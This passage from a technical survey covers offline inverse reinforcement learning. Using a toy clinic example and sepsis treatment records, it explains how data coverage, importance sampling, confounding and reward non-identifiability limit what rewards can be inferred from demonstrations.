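Steier notes that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, because evaluation needs coverage only along that policy's own trajectory. The requirement can be even weaker for linear models, where *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) gives a guarantee that requires data only in the feature directions relevant to that policy.

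Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a measure of this kind for LSTD, which they call feature-dynamics coverage. When every pair has its own parameter, it reduces to

C = Σ p(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where p is the candidate's discounted share of visits to each pair, q is the pair's share of the data, and the sum runs over all pairs. The leading term in the error of the estimated return is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of logged transitions. If the candidate itself produced the data, C is 1. For "always wait" in the clinic C is infinite, because p is positive for waiting in A and q is zero.

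Suppose 1% of the logged steps were waits in A. In world 1, the candidate spends all its time waiting in A, so C = 1/0.01 = 100, and the learner needs about 100 times as much data as it would if the candidate had produced the records. In world 2, waiting in B makes up half of the candidate's discounted visits, and the data cover it well, so C falls to about 25.

When there are fewer parameters than pairs, Amortila and colleagues measure coverage in a simplified system in which the current basis functions predict the next ones. They reject the smallest singular value of M as a measure of coverage because rescaling the basis functions changes it. Their own measure does not change under rescaling, but it assumes realisability, as do the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues.

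The bound can fail without realisability, as it does in the version of the clinic that uses the reward features as basis functions. The basis vector for waiting in A is (0, 0), so C is 0 and the bound implies a perfect estimate. That would be correct under realisability, because any linear function of (0, 0) is zero. But in world 2 the true value is (1, 0), so the estimate is wrong by 1.

Che lists results that separate the two requirements. Basis vectors that span the space are not enough for reliable offline learning, even if the model can represent the values of every policy. Coverage of all policies is enough under Bellman completeness. This assumption is stronger than realisability and requires that applying one step of the recursion to any function in the model gives another function in the model.

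The apprenticeship loop also has to choose its next candidate from the same data. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that picking a good policy can remain hard even when the learner knows the values almost exactly. In their construction, the learner knows that one of four functions is the optimal Q-function, the functions satisfy Bellman completeness, and the data cover the best policy to within a factor of 2. The number of samples needed still grows with the square root of the number of states, unless a large gap between the best and second-best actions makes the choice easier.

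### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs neither basis functions nor a transition model. It reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely the candidate was to produce it. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 14*, derives the weight by dividing the record's probability under the candidate by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves a product over the steps of the record:

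ρ = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_D(a_t | s_t),

where π_D is the demonstrator's policy. The estimated feature expectations are the average over records of ρ times the discounted sum of features. Brunskill lists two conditions for this estimate to be unbiased. The demonstrator must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take, and no hidden factor may influence both the actions and the outcomes.

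If the candidate policy is deterministic, π(a_t | s_t) is 1 when the policy chooses the logged action and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement gives the whole record a weight of zero. Suppose each record has 20 steps and the policy agrees with the logged action 80% of the time, independently at each step. Then about 1.2% of records (0.8²⁰) have a nonzero weight. At 50% agreement, the share is about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

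The sepsis records that Lee and colleagues used cover 17,898 patients, with up to 20 four-hour steps each. If every stay lasted all 20 steps and the demonstrator chose the candidate policy's action with probability 0.8 at each step, about 200 patients' records would match the candidate throughout. Each would need a weight of 1.25²⁰, or about 87, to account for the records that didn't match. At a probability of 0.5, most likely no record would match, and any that did would have a weight of about a million.

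*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a common diagnostic, the effective sample size, which is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² for records with weights wᵢ. If only 200 records have nonzero weights and those weights are equal, it is 200, regardless of the dataset's size. If those 200 weights differ, it is lower.

High variance in the weights can be hard to notice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a worked example in which the variance is 2.8 for records of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the rare trajectories responsible for most of the true variance never appeared in the sample. A learner that checks its own variance could therefore treat a useless estimate as reliable.

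Better coverage doesn't solve this problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that importance sampling has exponential variance for a deterministic policy even when the actions in the data were chosen uniformly at random. Such data contain every action, and a step-by-step method could use them well.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each step only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect earlier features. In the example with 80% agreement, about 11% of the records still count at the tenth step. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Brunskill notes that this often lowers the variance a great deal but introduces a bias. With a single record, the expected estimate is the value of the policy that produced the data. This bias is a problem for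 reward inference because it makes the candidate look like the demonstrator, and the reward weights come from the difference between the two.

A batch learner rarely knows the demonstrator's action probabilities, so it has to estimate the denominators of the importance weights. According to *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025), using estimated probabilities can lower variance in large samples but increase bias in small ones. The bound on that bias grows exponentially with the length of the records unless the candidate policy matches the demonstrator's.

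In the clinic, "always wait" differs from every record at the first step, so all the weights are zero and ordinary importance sampling returns (0, 0). Weighted importance sampling divides zero by zero and gives no answer, which at least makes the failure visible. For "always treat", the per-decision version counts the first dose, then drops the record at the second step. Its estimate is (0, 1), the same as in the last three rows of the table.

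Another way to avoid long products is to weight each transition by the candidate policy's share of visits to that state-action pair, divided by the pair's share of the data. The learner must also estimate this ratio. Amortila and colleagues note that minimax weight learning, a leading method for estimating it, is equivalent to LSTD when its functions are linear, so it has the same matrix and singularities.

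### Deep successor feature networks

Lee and colleagues replace the linear model with a neural network, μ_θ(s, a), which takes a state and an action and outputs estimated feature expectations. Another name for these is successor features, hence "deep successor feature network". For each logged transition from (s, a) to s′, training moves the output towards the target

y = φ(s, a) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) μ_θ(s′, a′), with the sum running over next actions a′.

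At the end of a record, the target is φ(s, a). The loss is the average squared distance between μ_θ(s, a) and y. Building a target partly from the network's own output is called bootstrapping. It lets the network combine single steps from different patients, so no single record has to agree with the candidate throughout.

Every pair (s, a) comes from the data, but (s′, a′) often does not, because the candidate policy chooses a′. When its choice differs from the clinician's, the target includes a network output that training has never compared with a logged transition. The same can happen at the end of the calculation, when the learner evaluates the network at an initial state with the candidate's first action.

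In the sepsis data, a state consists of 46 measurements and an action is one of five dose levels. Exact states hardly ever repeat, so each usually appears with only one dose, and the network has to generalise from similar patients for the other four. If clinicians rarely give a high dose to patients with normal blood pressure, there are few such cases to generalise from.

Lee and colleagues hold back 30% of the data for validation and stop training when the loss on these transitions falls below a threshold. The clinic shows why that check cannot detect the error. Suppose the candidate is "always treat", and let x be the network's output for treating in B, a pair that is missing from the data. The loss is zero whenever

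μ_θ(A, treat) = (0, 1) + 0.5x and μ_θ(B, wait) = (1, 0) + 0.5x.

The network can satisfy both equations for any x. The correct x is (2, 2), which gives the right estimate for "always treat", (1, 2). If x is (10, 10), the estimate is (5, 6), and if x is (0, 0), it is (0, 1). The held-out records contain the same two pairs as the training records, so the validation loss is zero in all three cases.

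A low loss shows that the network's outputs are consistent with each other on logged transitions, but they may still not match what would happen to patients. Observed outcomes can be used to check that match only for the demonstrator's own policy. Lee and colleagues also use prioritised experience replay, which draws logged transitions with large errors more often during training but doesn't add any new state-action pairs.

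### The warm start

Lee and colleagues avoid a cold start by first training an imitation policy, using what they call transition-regularised imitation learning. A single network predicts both the clinician's action from the state and the next state from the state and that action. Its loss is the error in the predicted action plus a multiple of the error in the predicted next state. Predicting the next state encourages the shared hidden layers to represent how patients change as well as what clinicians do. Lee and colleagues then use the trained policy as the first candidate and the hidden layers as the features of the reward.

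In the sepsis experiment, the successor feature network did not converge without the warm start, but with it the loop usually converged in fewer than five rounds. The baselines received the same initial policy and features, yet LSTD-mu still matched far fewer of the clinicians' decisions. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to LSTD-mu being sensitive to the data's narrow coverage.

A good starting point protects only the first evaluation. For each new reward, Lee and colleagues use a deep Q-network to find the best policy by comparing all the actions in each state, logged or not. If the Q-network overestimates the value of an untried action, the next candidate policy is more likely to choose it. The successor feature network must then evaluate a policy that may choose actions outside the data because of an estimation error.

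### Learned models and counterfactual histories

Simulating in a learned transition model gives every candidate policy a complete trajectory, but it adds no observations of actions missing from the dataset. Amortila and colleagues note that LSTD and the model-based estimate are the same when each state-action pair has its own parameters. Switching from LSTD to a model adds information only if the model correctly relates different pairs to each other.

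Bica and colleagues take an approach between simulation and bootstrapping, which they call counterfactual μ-learning. They train a model to predict the potential outcome E[Y(a) | h], the next measurements expected if a patient with history h received treatment a. This prediction is the feature vector in the reward, so the weights describe how much clinicians care about each predicted effect. It is also combined with h and a to form the next history, h′.

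The algorithm then updates its estimate for h and a in the direction of

φ(h, a) + γ Σ π(a′ | h′) μ(h′, a′), with the sum running over next actions a′.

The starting history comes from the data, but the algorithm can choose any action because the model predicts what follows. These predictions provide targets for unlogged actions, whereas the successor feature network has no targets for them. Bica and colleagues argue that this removes the need for a warm start, and they begin with a policy optimal for random reward weights.

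One simplification is that the predicted history contains the average outcome instead of a range of possible outcomes. If an untreated patient is equally likely to become stable or remain unstable, the model continues with one half-stable patient. No real patient is half stable, and a policy that treats only unstable patients has no clear action for that state.

### Confounding and overlap

Bica and colleagues state three assumptions under which the records identify the effects of treatment:

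- Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the treatment the patient actually received.
- Overlap means that every treatment has a nonzero probability after every history.
- No hidden confounding means that the record includes everything that influences both the choice of treatment and its outcome.

The clinic violates overlap because nobody waits with an unstable patient. A counterfactual model must still predict the effect of waiting, and that prediction replaces the assumed recovery probability p in the apprenticeship loop. Overlap holds if the demonstrator's choices are random enough, which is more consistent with the softmax model of behaviour than with exact optimality.

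Even when overlap holds, recorded confounders can cause bias, because clinicians choose treatments based on measurements that earlier treatments have already changed. In an example from Bica and colleagues, doctors treat patients whose tumours have been growing for some time. If those patients are also more prone to severe side effects, a simple regression may make the treatment look harmful. Methods that correct this either reweight the patients so that treatment no longer depends on their history, or learn a representation of the history that does not predict the treatment.

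Bica and colleagues tested such corrections on 10,000 simulated trajectories from an expert with known reward weights. Their method recovered the weights most accurately. A standard supervised model with access to the full history found the right trade-off between tumour size and side effects, but its weights varied much more from run to run. A model that used only the current measurements failed to recover the weights. The simulated expert acted on the recorded history alone, so the assumption of no hidden confounding was guaranteed to hold.

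Long histories make coverage harder to judge. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies problems in which the learner sees observations but not the hidden state. It distinguishes between action coverage and belief coverage. Action coverage means that every action has a non-negligible probability in the data, while belief coverage means that the recorded histories span the hidden states. For example, medical records can include every treatment but lack the histories needed to distinguish patients who look similar but have different hidden states.

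No correction based on recorded variables can remove the bias from a hidden confounder. Suppose the clinician now waits instead of treating an unstable patient, but so rarely that the demonstrator's feature expectations stay close to (1, 1). The clinician waits only when the patient looks well, which varies from step to step and is not recorded. Without treatment, half of all unstable patients would recover in one step, but 80% of those the clinician leaves untreated do.

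A model fitted to these records predicts a recovery probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the apprenticeship loop, the inferred worth of a stable day is 2(1 + p)/(1 − p) doses, so the error raises it from 6 doses to 18. Collecting more records in the same way would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise without correcting it.

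## What could unlimited data of the same kind reveal?

A larger dataset reduces estimation error, the difference between the frequencies in a finite sample and the underlying probabilities. If the clinic's files include 100 cases of a clinician waiting while a patient was unstable, the standard error of the estimated recovery probability p is at most 0.05. With 10,000 such cases, it is at most 0.005. More data does not fix missing support, because if the clinician never waits when a patient is unstable, the files contain no such cases, however many patients they cover, and p could still be anything from 0 to 1.

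In a finite dataset, the two problems can look alike. A clinician who waits with one unstable patient in a thousand has a 61% chance of treating all of the next 500, so 500 files without a wait could come from this clinician or from one who never waits. We can separate the problems by imagining unlimited records, which would give the learner every recorded frequency exactly. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues work out what the learner could then conclude about the reward.

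### Two definitions of a feasible reward

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Earlier theoretical work required the policy to be optimal in every state, including those the demonstrator never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that no other policy earns a higher expected return from the starting states, so the demonstrator's action must be the best one in each state the demonstrator visits.

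Suppose the clinic had a third state, C, for patients in intensive care, and the clinician's patients never reached it. Under the older definition, whether a reward is feasible depends on what the clinician would do in C, which no record shows. The newer definition doesn't require this information. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the newer definition is enough for training a policy with the reward, because a policy that makes the clinician's choices from the start never reaches C either.

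The original clinic has only states A and B, and the clinician visits both, so the two definitions agree. With a discount factor of 0.5, the clinician's policy is worth 2r(B, wait) from B and r(A, treat) + r(B, wait) from A. In world 1, where untreated patients stay unstable, waiting once in A and then returning to the clinician's policy earns r(A, wait) plus half the value of A. Treating in A is therefore optimal if

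r(A, wait) ≤ ½ [r(A, treat) + r(B, wait)].

In world 2, waiting leads to B just as treatment does, so the two futures cancel and the condition becomes

r(A, wait) ≤ r(A, treat).

The true reward gives −1 for treating in A, 0 for waiting in A and 2 for waiting in B. It meets the condition in world 1, since 0 is less than 0.5, but not in world 2, since 0 is more than −1.

### Why partial coverage hides both sets

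The clinic example also shows why no algorithm can learn the feasible set from such data. Both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, so any algorithm must give the same answers equally often in both. The two feasible sets differ by some distance c > 0. To learn the set, the algorithm would have to come closer than c/2 to the correct one more than half the time in each world. No single answer can be that close to both sets, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1 and cannot both exceed 1/2.

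Lazzati and colleagues prove this for the older definition whenever at least one state-action pair is missing from the data, even if the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. Their own definition has the same problem unless every missing pair is in a state that no policy can reach from the start. The learner can ignore those pairs.

### Rewards that certainly fit and rewards that may fit

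Since the feasible set itself is out of reach, Lazzati and colleagues place it between two sets that a learner can find:

- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition model consistent with the data.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under at least one such model.

If the data cover every state-action pair, only one model is consistent with them and all three sets coincide.

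The sub-feasible and super-feasible sets are the tightest inner and outer bounds on the feasible set that can be learned from the data. Any set larger than the sub-feasible set includes a reward that is infeasible in some world consistent with the data. That world would produce the same records, so the learner would include the reward there too and could not guarantee that all the rewards in its set are feasible. Any set smaller than the super-feasible set leaves out a reward that is feasible in some consistent world, and that world may be the real one.

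For a recovery probability p, the condition for treating in A to be optimal is

r(A, wait) ≤ ½ [(1 + p) r(A, treat) + (1 − p) r(B, wait)].

The table sets the rewards for the two recorded choices to their true values, −1 and 2, and shows how high the reward for waiting in A can then be.

| Records of waiting in A | Certain to fit up to | May fit up to | True reward, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.5 | May fit |
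| Unlimited, no patient recovers (world 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Certain to fit |
| Unlimited, every patient recovers (world 2) | −1 | −1 | Ruled out |

In between, the true reward fits if and only if p is at most 1/3. The other missing record, treatment in B, doesn't affect whether it fits, because waiting in B earns 2 and keeps the patient in the best state, while treating earns 1 and cannot lead to a better state.

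The older definition would leave almost nothing certain. Lazzati and colleagues study problems with a fixed number of steps, in which the reward can change from step to step, and suppose that at every step the records miss at least one state, such as C. The learner doesn't know the clinician's action in C, so a reward is certain to fit only if every action there is equally good, wherever it might lead. This requires all the states that could come next to have the same value. From the second step onwards, every action the demonstrator takes at a given step must then have the same reward, so a stable day is worth no more than an unstable one.

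### What demonstrations alone can never certify

Now suppose that the dataset contains only demonstrations and that the demonstrator is deterministic, which means always choosing the same action in a given state. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the sub-feasible set then gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. The argument has five steps:

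1. Take a reward that is certain to be feasible, a state s that the demonstrator visits, the recorded action e and an alternative b.
2. In every consistent world, e must be at least as good as b, so r(s, e) + F(e) ≥ r(s, b) + F(b), where F is the expected discounted value from the next state onwards.
3. No record shows where b leads, so in one consistent world it leads straight to the most valuable state that the demonstrator could be in at the next step.
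4. In that world F(b) is at least F(e), because e also leads to states that the demonstrator visits, and their average value can't exceed the highest.
5. The inequality in step 2 then holds only if r(s, e) is at least r(s, b).

The true reward in the clinic gives −1 for treating in A and 0 for waiting there, so we can never certify it from demonstrations alone. It fails in World 2, which is consistent with the data, and more files of treated patients would not rule that world out.

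If the reward has to be linear in the two features, even fewer rewards are certain to fit. The weight on the drug can't be negative, because treating must earn at least as much as waiting in A, and it can't be positive, because waiting must earn at least as much as treating in B. The only rewards certain to fit therefore give the drug a weight of 0 and stability a weight of 0 or more. Anyone who reported these rewards as the clinician's preferences would conclude that the clinician doesn't mind giving drugs.

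This is a serious limitation because many decisions worth explaining involve immediate harm for a later benefit. A surgeon, for example, operates despite the pain and risk of the operation. Any reward that describes such a choice gives the chosen action less immediate reward than the alternative, and the result excludes such rewards from the sub-feasible set. A reward of 0 for every action the demonstrator takes and −1 for every other action is always certain to fit, but it only restates the policy. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning from such data is close to behavioural cloning and has the same limitations.

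Certainty is a demanding standard, however. The true reward stays in the super-feasible set, and a doctor who knows that unstable patients rarely recover untreated could reasonably choose it based on that knowledge rather than on the files. The result also requires a deterministic demonstrator, because a clinician who occasionally waits eventually produces the missing records.

### What records of the alternative add

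Lazzati and colleagues also prove a converse. If the learner knows the next-state probabilities for an alternative action b, and they differ from those for the demonstrator's action e, then some reward function in the sub-feasible set gives b more immediate reward than e. Because the learner can calculate the future value of both actions, a reward function that makes F(e) larger than F(b) can also make r(s, b) larger than r(s, e). If both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, as with two equivalent drugs, F(e) equals F(b) and the earlier restriction applies, so r(s, b) cannot exceed r(s, e).

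In world 1, records of waiting in A are enough to certify the true reward. Treating is worth −1 + ½ · 4 = 1, because it moves the patient to state B, where the clinician's policy is worth 4. Waiting once is worth 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5, because the patient stays in A, where the policy is worth 1. Treating is therefore better, even though its immediate reward is −1.

A few records of untreated patients can be enough to reach this conclusion. The true reward fits if p is at most 1/3. If p were higher, the chance that eight untreated patients in a row would fail to recover in one step would be below (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. Eight such cases would therefore certify the true reward with 95% confidence, provided nobody chose these patients because they seemed unlikely to recover. Additional records of treated patients would not change this calculation.

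In world 2, treating is a mistake under the true reward. A learner who assumes that the clinician acts optimally would therefore rule out that reward after seeing the same kind of record, and wrongly conclude that the clinician has different preferences.

### What the required sample size depends on

Lazzati and colleagues also calculate how much data a learner needs to estimate the two sets. Their simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the transitions by counting and treats every pair missing from the data as unknown. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations it needs is at most about

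ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator takes a particular action in a particular state at a given step. If ρ is 1% and δ is 5%, this is about 300 demonstrations. The desired accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, because a deterministic demonstrator reveals the action for a state in a single visit.

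Estimating the transitions is more expensive. The main term in the number of additional trajectories is

H³ Z ln(1/δ) (ln(1/δ) + S_max) / ε²,

where H is the number of steps, Z is the number of state-action pairs that the behavioural policy can reach, counted separately at each step, S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and ε is the allowed error. Halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. Z and S_max count only what the data can contain, and pairs outside the data add no error because the two target sets already allow for every possible outcome there.

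The bound therefore describes only how quickly the estimates approach the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets. The distance between those sets depends on what the data leave out, so in the clinic example the limits of −1 and 0.5 in the first row of the table are the same at every sample size.

Rare pairs increase the number of trajectories needed if the learned rewards must be accurate for every pair, not just on average over the data. That number then grows in proportion to 1/ρ, with ρ now measured for the behavioural policy. A learner can reduce it by treating rarely visited pairs as unknown, but this makes the sub-feasible set smaller and the super-feasible set larger. Another algorithm, PIRLO, can also test whether a proposed reward belongs to the estimated sets. It adds a safety margin to the transition estimates so that, with high probability, its smaller set contains only feasible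 rewards and its larger set contains all of them. However, the margin adds a term to the sample size that grows with H⁶.

### Pessimism close to the demonstrator

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the older definition of the feasible set but aim for a weaker guarantee. They start from a formula that generates feasible rewards. Choose any value V(s) for each state and any gap g(s, a) of at least 0 for each action the demonstrator does not take, with g = 0 for the demonstrator's own actions. In the clinic's discounted notation, the demonstrator is then optimal for the reward

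r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − g(s, a), with the sum running over next states s′.

The algorithm estimates P by counting and subtracts a penalty that is larger when there are fewer recorded visits. This is pessimistic because, with high probability, the learned reward is never higher than the reward the formula would give with the true transitions.

In world 1 of the clinic example, the true rewards in A are −1 for treating and 0 for waiting. These follow from V(A) = 1, V(B) = 4 and a gap of 0.5 for waiting in A. With many demonstrations, the algorithm learns a reward of almost exactly −1 for treating. It has no records of waiting, so its estimate of the future value is 0 and the penalty takes its maximum. If that maximum is 2, the learned reward for waiting is 1 − 0 − 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The algorithm therefore ranks waiting below treating, although waiting has the higher true immediate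 reward.

Such a reward can still be useful for planning. Suppose it never exceeds the true reward and gives nearly the correct return for some near-optimal policy. The policy that is best under the learned reward has a learned return at least as high as the near-optimal policy's, which is close to the near-optimal policy's true return. Since the best policy's true return is at least as high as its learned return, it must perform nearly as well as the near-optimal one.

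Zhao and colleagues measure the error of the learned reward only along the path of one chosen policy. The number of episodes they need grows with C*, an average version of the concentrability coefficient for this policy. If the data are demonstrations and the chosen policy is the demonstrator's, C* is 1 and they need at most about H³S²/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states.

They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² episodes of offline data, where A is the number of actions. If there are no more states than actions, this lower bound matches their general upper bound except for the horizon and logarithmic factors. They conclude that in this setting, inferring rewards is no harder than ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

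Lazzati and colleagues object that the older feasible set is an unrealistic target unless the data cover the whole space, and that the guarantee is useful only when the data stay close to the demonstrator's behaviour. The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. A reward of −1.5 for waiting could serve a hospital that wants a policy as good as its clinicians', but not a researcher who wants to know what the clinicians value.

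### Larger problems and imperfect demonstrators

The bounds so far treat each state separately, which is impractical when there are many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, consider linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. With this structure, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. But they prove that learning the feasible set still requires more samples of the demonstrator's actions as the number of states grows, unless the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy.

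*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof that finding the feasible rewards can require at least one sample per state. The demonstrator makes a single decision between two actions in one of S states, and the reward is θ for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible if the demonstrator always picks action 1, but only θ = 0 is feasible if it picks action 2 in even one state. A learner with fewer than S samples hasn't seen every state, so it can't tell which case holds.

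They replace the yes-or-no test of whether a reward is feasible with a measure of how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over cake and soup. The shortfall is 0.01 if the reward is 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and it rises to 1 if the muffin's reward drops to 0. Neither reward is feasible, but the first is much closer to being feasible.

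In the clinic example, suppose the reward is 1 for each stable step and −k for each dose, where k is between 0 and 1. In the worst world consistent with the data, the patient would have recovered without the dose, so the shortfall is the penalty for one unnecessary dose, k. A reward with a dose penalty of 0.01 therefore fits to within 0.01 in every consistent world. The true reward, rescaled so that a stable step is worth 1, has a dose penalty of 0.5 and could miss by 0.5. The graded measure makes the negative result much less severe when the immediate penalties are small, but it helps little when they are large.

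For learners that can explore, the 2024 paper proves that classifying rewards this way takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes in the worst case, and its algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. *Reward Compatibility* adds an algorithm for fixed datasets with a small number of states. This algorithm needs more data as the smallest nonzero visit probability falls. The paper leaves the case of fixed datasets in linear decision processes open because its definition of coverage does not carry over to them.

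*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible one. A reward stays in the set of candidate rewards only if it is consistent with every limit, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside those pairs.

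Kim and colleagues scale rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all pairs. A reward for pure copying, for example, gives 1/n to each of the n pairs visited so far. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators all earn the maximum of 1/n per step, while the new one earns only (1 − α)/n. The shortfall is α/n, so any limit below that removes the copying reward from the set.

In world 1 of the clinic, the copying reward gives ½ for treating in A and ½ for waiting in B. A colleague who always waits gets no reward under it and falls short by ½. Under the true reward, shifted and rescaled in the same way, the colleague falls short by only 1/12. A limit of 0.1 on this shortfall would therefore rule out the copying reward and keep the true one.

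Kim and colleagues also prove that demonstrators with sufficiently varied behaviour can narrow the set to rewards under which the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They extend the method to offline data with function approximation, and it outperformed the baselines in tests on grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model. Their theorems assume that the transitions are known and the limits are correct. In the clinic, the transitions would have to come from records like the colleague's, and a limit of 0.05 for the colleague would remove the true reward as well.

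## How can a reward fit the behaviour and reveal no preference?

Missing transitions are only one source of ambiguity. Even when a learner knows every transition probability and the demonstrator's exact policy, many rewards still fit the behaviour, and some of them only encode the policy itself.

### Two rewards that restate the policy

If a demonstrator always chooses the same action in a given state, a reward of 0 for recorded actions and −1 for all others fits the behaviour under any transition probabilities, because no policy can earn more than 0. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions a similar reward. It also mentions a constant reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal.

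In the softmax model, the reward also has to reproduce how often the demonstrator chooses each action. With two actions, the zero/minus-one reward gives the recorded action a probability of 73% in every state, because the Q-values always differ by 1. A more consistent demonstrator needs a larger gap. The logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities has exactly the right one:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

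*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes this log-policy reward as its starting point. A short proof shows that it fits perfectly:

1. Suppose that the value of every state is 0.
2. The future then adds nothing, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) = log π(a | s).
3. The value of a state is then log Σ exp Q(s, b) = log Σ π(b | s) = log 1 = 0, which agrees with step 1. The equations for the values have only one solution, so this is it.
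4. The softmax rule therefore gives action a the probability π(a | s) / 1, which is the demonstrator's own probability.

Suppose a clinician treats unstable patients 99% of the time and waits 1% of the time. The log-policy reward is then about −0.01 for treating and −4.6 for waiting. These numbers are only the logarithms of the two probabilities, though they could be mistaken for a strong preference for treatment. A clinician who dislikes giving the drug but wants patients to recover could produce the same numbers, and so could one who follows a hospital protocol without caring about either. If the clinician waits with stable patients just as consistently, the log-policy reward is the zero/minus-one reward multiplied by 4.6 and lowered by 0.01.

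Some well-known algorithms return this reward or something close to it. Kang shows that if adversarial IRL training succeeds completely, the learned score equals log π(a | s), which could also be obtained by estimating the demonstrator's policy directly. Turning that score into a reward requires further conditions, including deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, whose choices depend only on the immediate reward. If the real demonstrator looks ahead, the inferred immediate reward for an action includes its later benefits.

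### The full family of equivalent rewards

The softmax rule depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state. Adding a number Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s therefore changes nothing about the behaviour. It raises the value of s by Φ(s) too, and since the reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state, the new reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

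This change is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. Along a trajectory, the added terms are Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁), then γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. When summed, these cancel except for Φ(s₀), which no later choice can affect. Shaping therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged as well, so the reward is ambiguous even if the demonstrator never errs.

In the softmax model, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity once the transitions and the discount factor are fixed. Take any reward that produces the policy π, and let V be its value function. The softmax rule implies that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

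r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

So every reward that fits is the log-policy reward shaped by its own value function, V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state, which leaves one free number per state. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the clinic, there are four rewards and only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

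The free numbers V(A) and V(B) matter for learning what the clinician values, because they are the values of having an unstable patient and a stable one. The policy shows that treatment is the better choice in A, but not how much of that advantage comes from the treatment itself and how much from the stability that follows. Incomplete data add more freedom because rewards can also change on state-action pairs that the demonstrator never reaches, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

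### How a normalisation changes the story

A normalisation is an added assumption that selects one reward from the family. The most common one is that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) justify this assumption on the economic grounds that a firm typically earns nothing in a market it does not enter. They applied it to airlines' decisions about which markets to enter.

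Kang points out that an anchoring assumption fixes the location of the reward without restricting which preferences the model can represent. Whatever the behaviour, exactly one reward in the family satisfies the assumption. The assumption therefore never makes the fit worse, so a poor fit can't be evidence that the assumption is wrong.

Suppose the clinician treats 99% of unstable patients and waits with 99% of stable ones. The records are unlimited, and the rare waits show that untreated patients stay unstable, as in world 1. The discount factor is still 0.5. All four rewards below reproduce the clinician's choice probabilities exactly.

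| Assumption | Treat in A | Wait in A | Treat in B | Wait in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has value 0 (log-policy reward) | −0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| Waiting earns 0 | 9.2 | 0 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Treating earns 0 | 0 | −2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Linear in "stable" and "drug given" | −4.6 | 0 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

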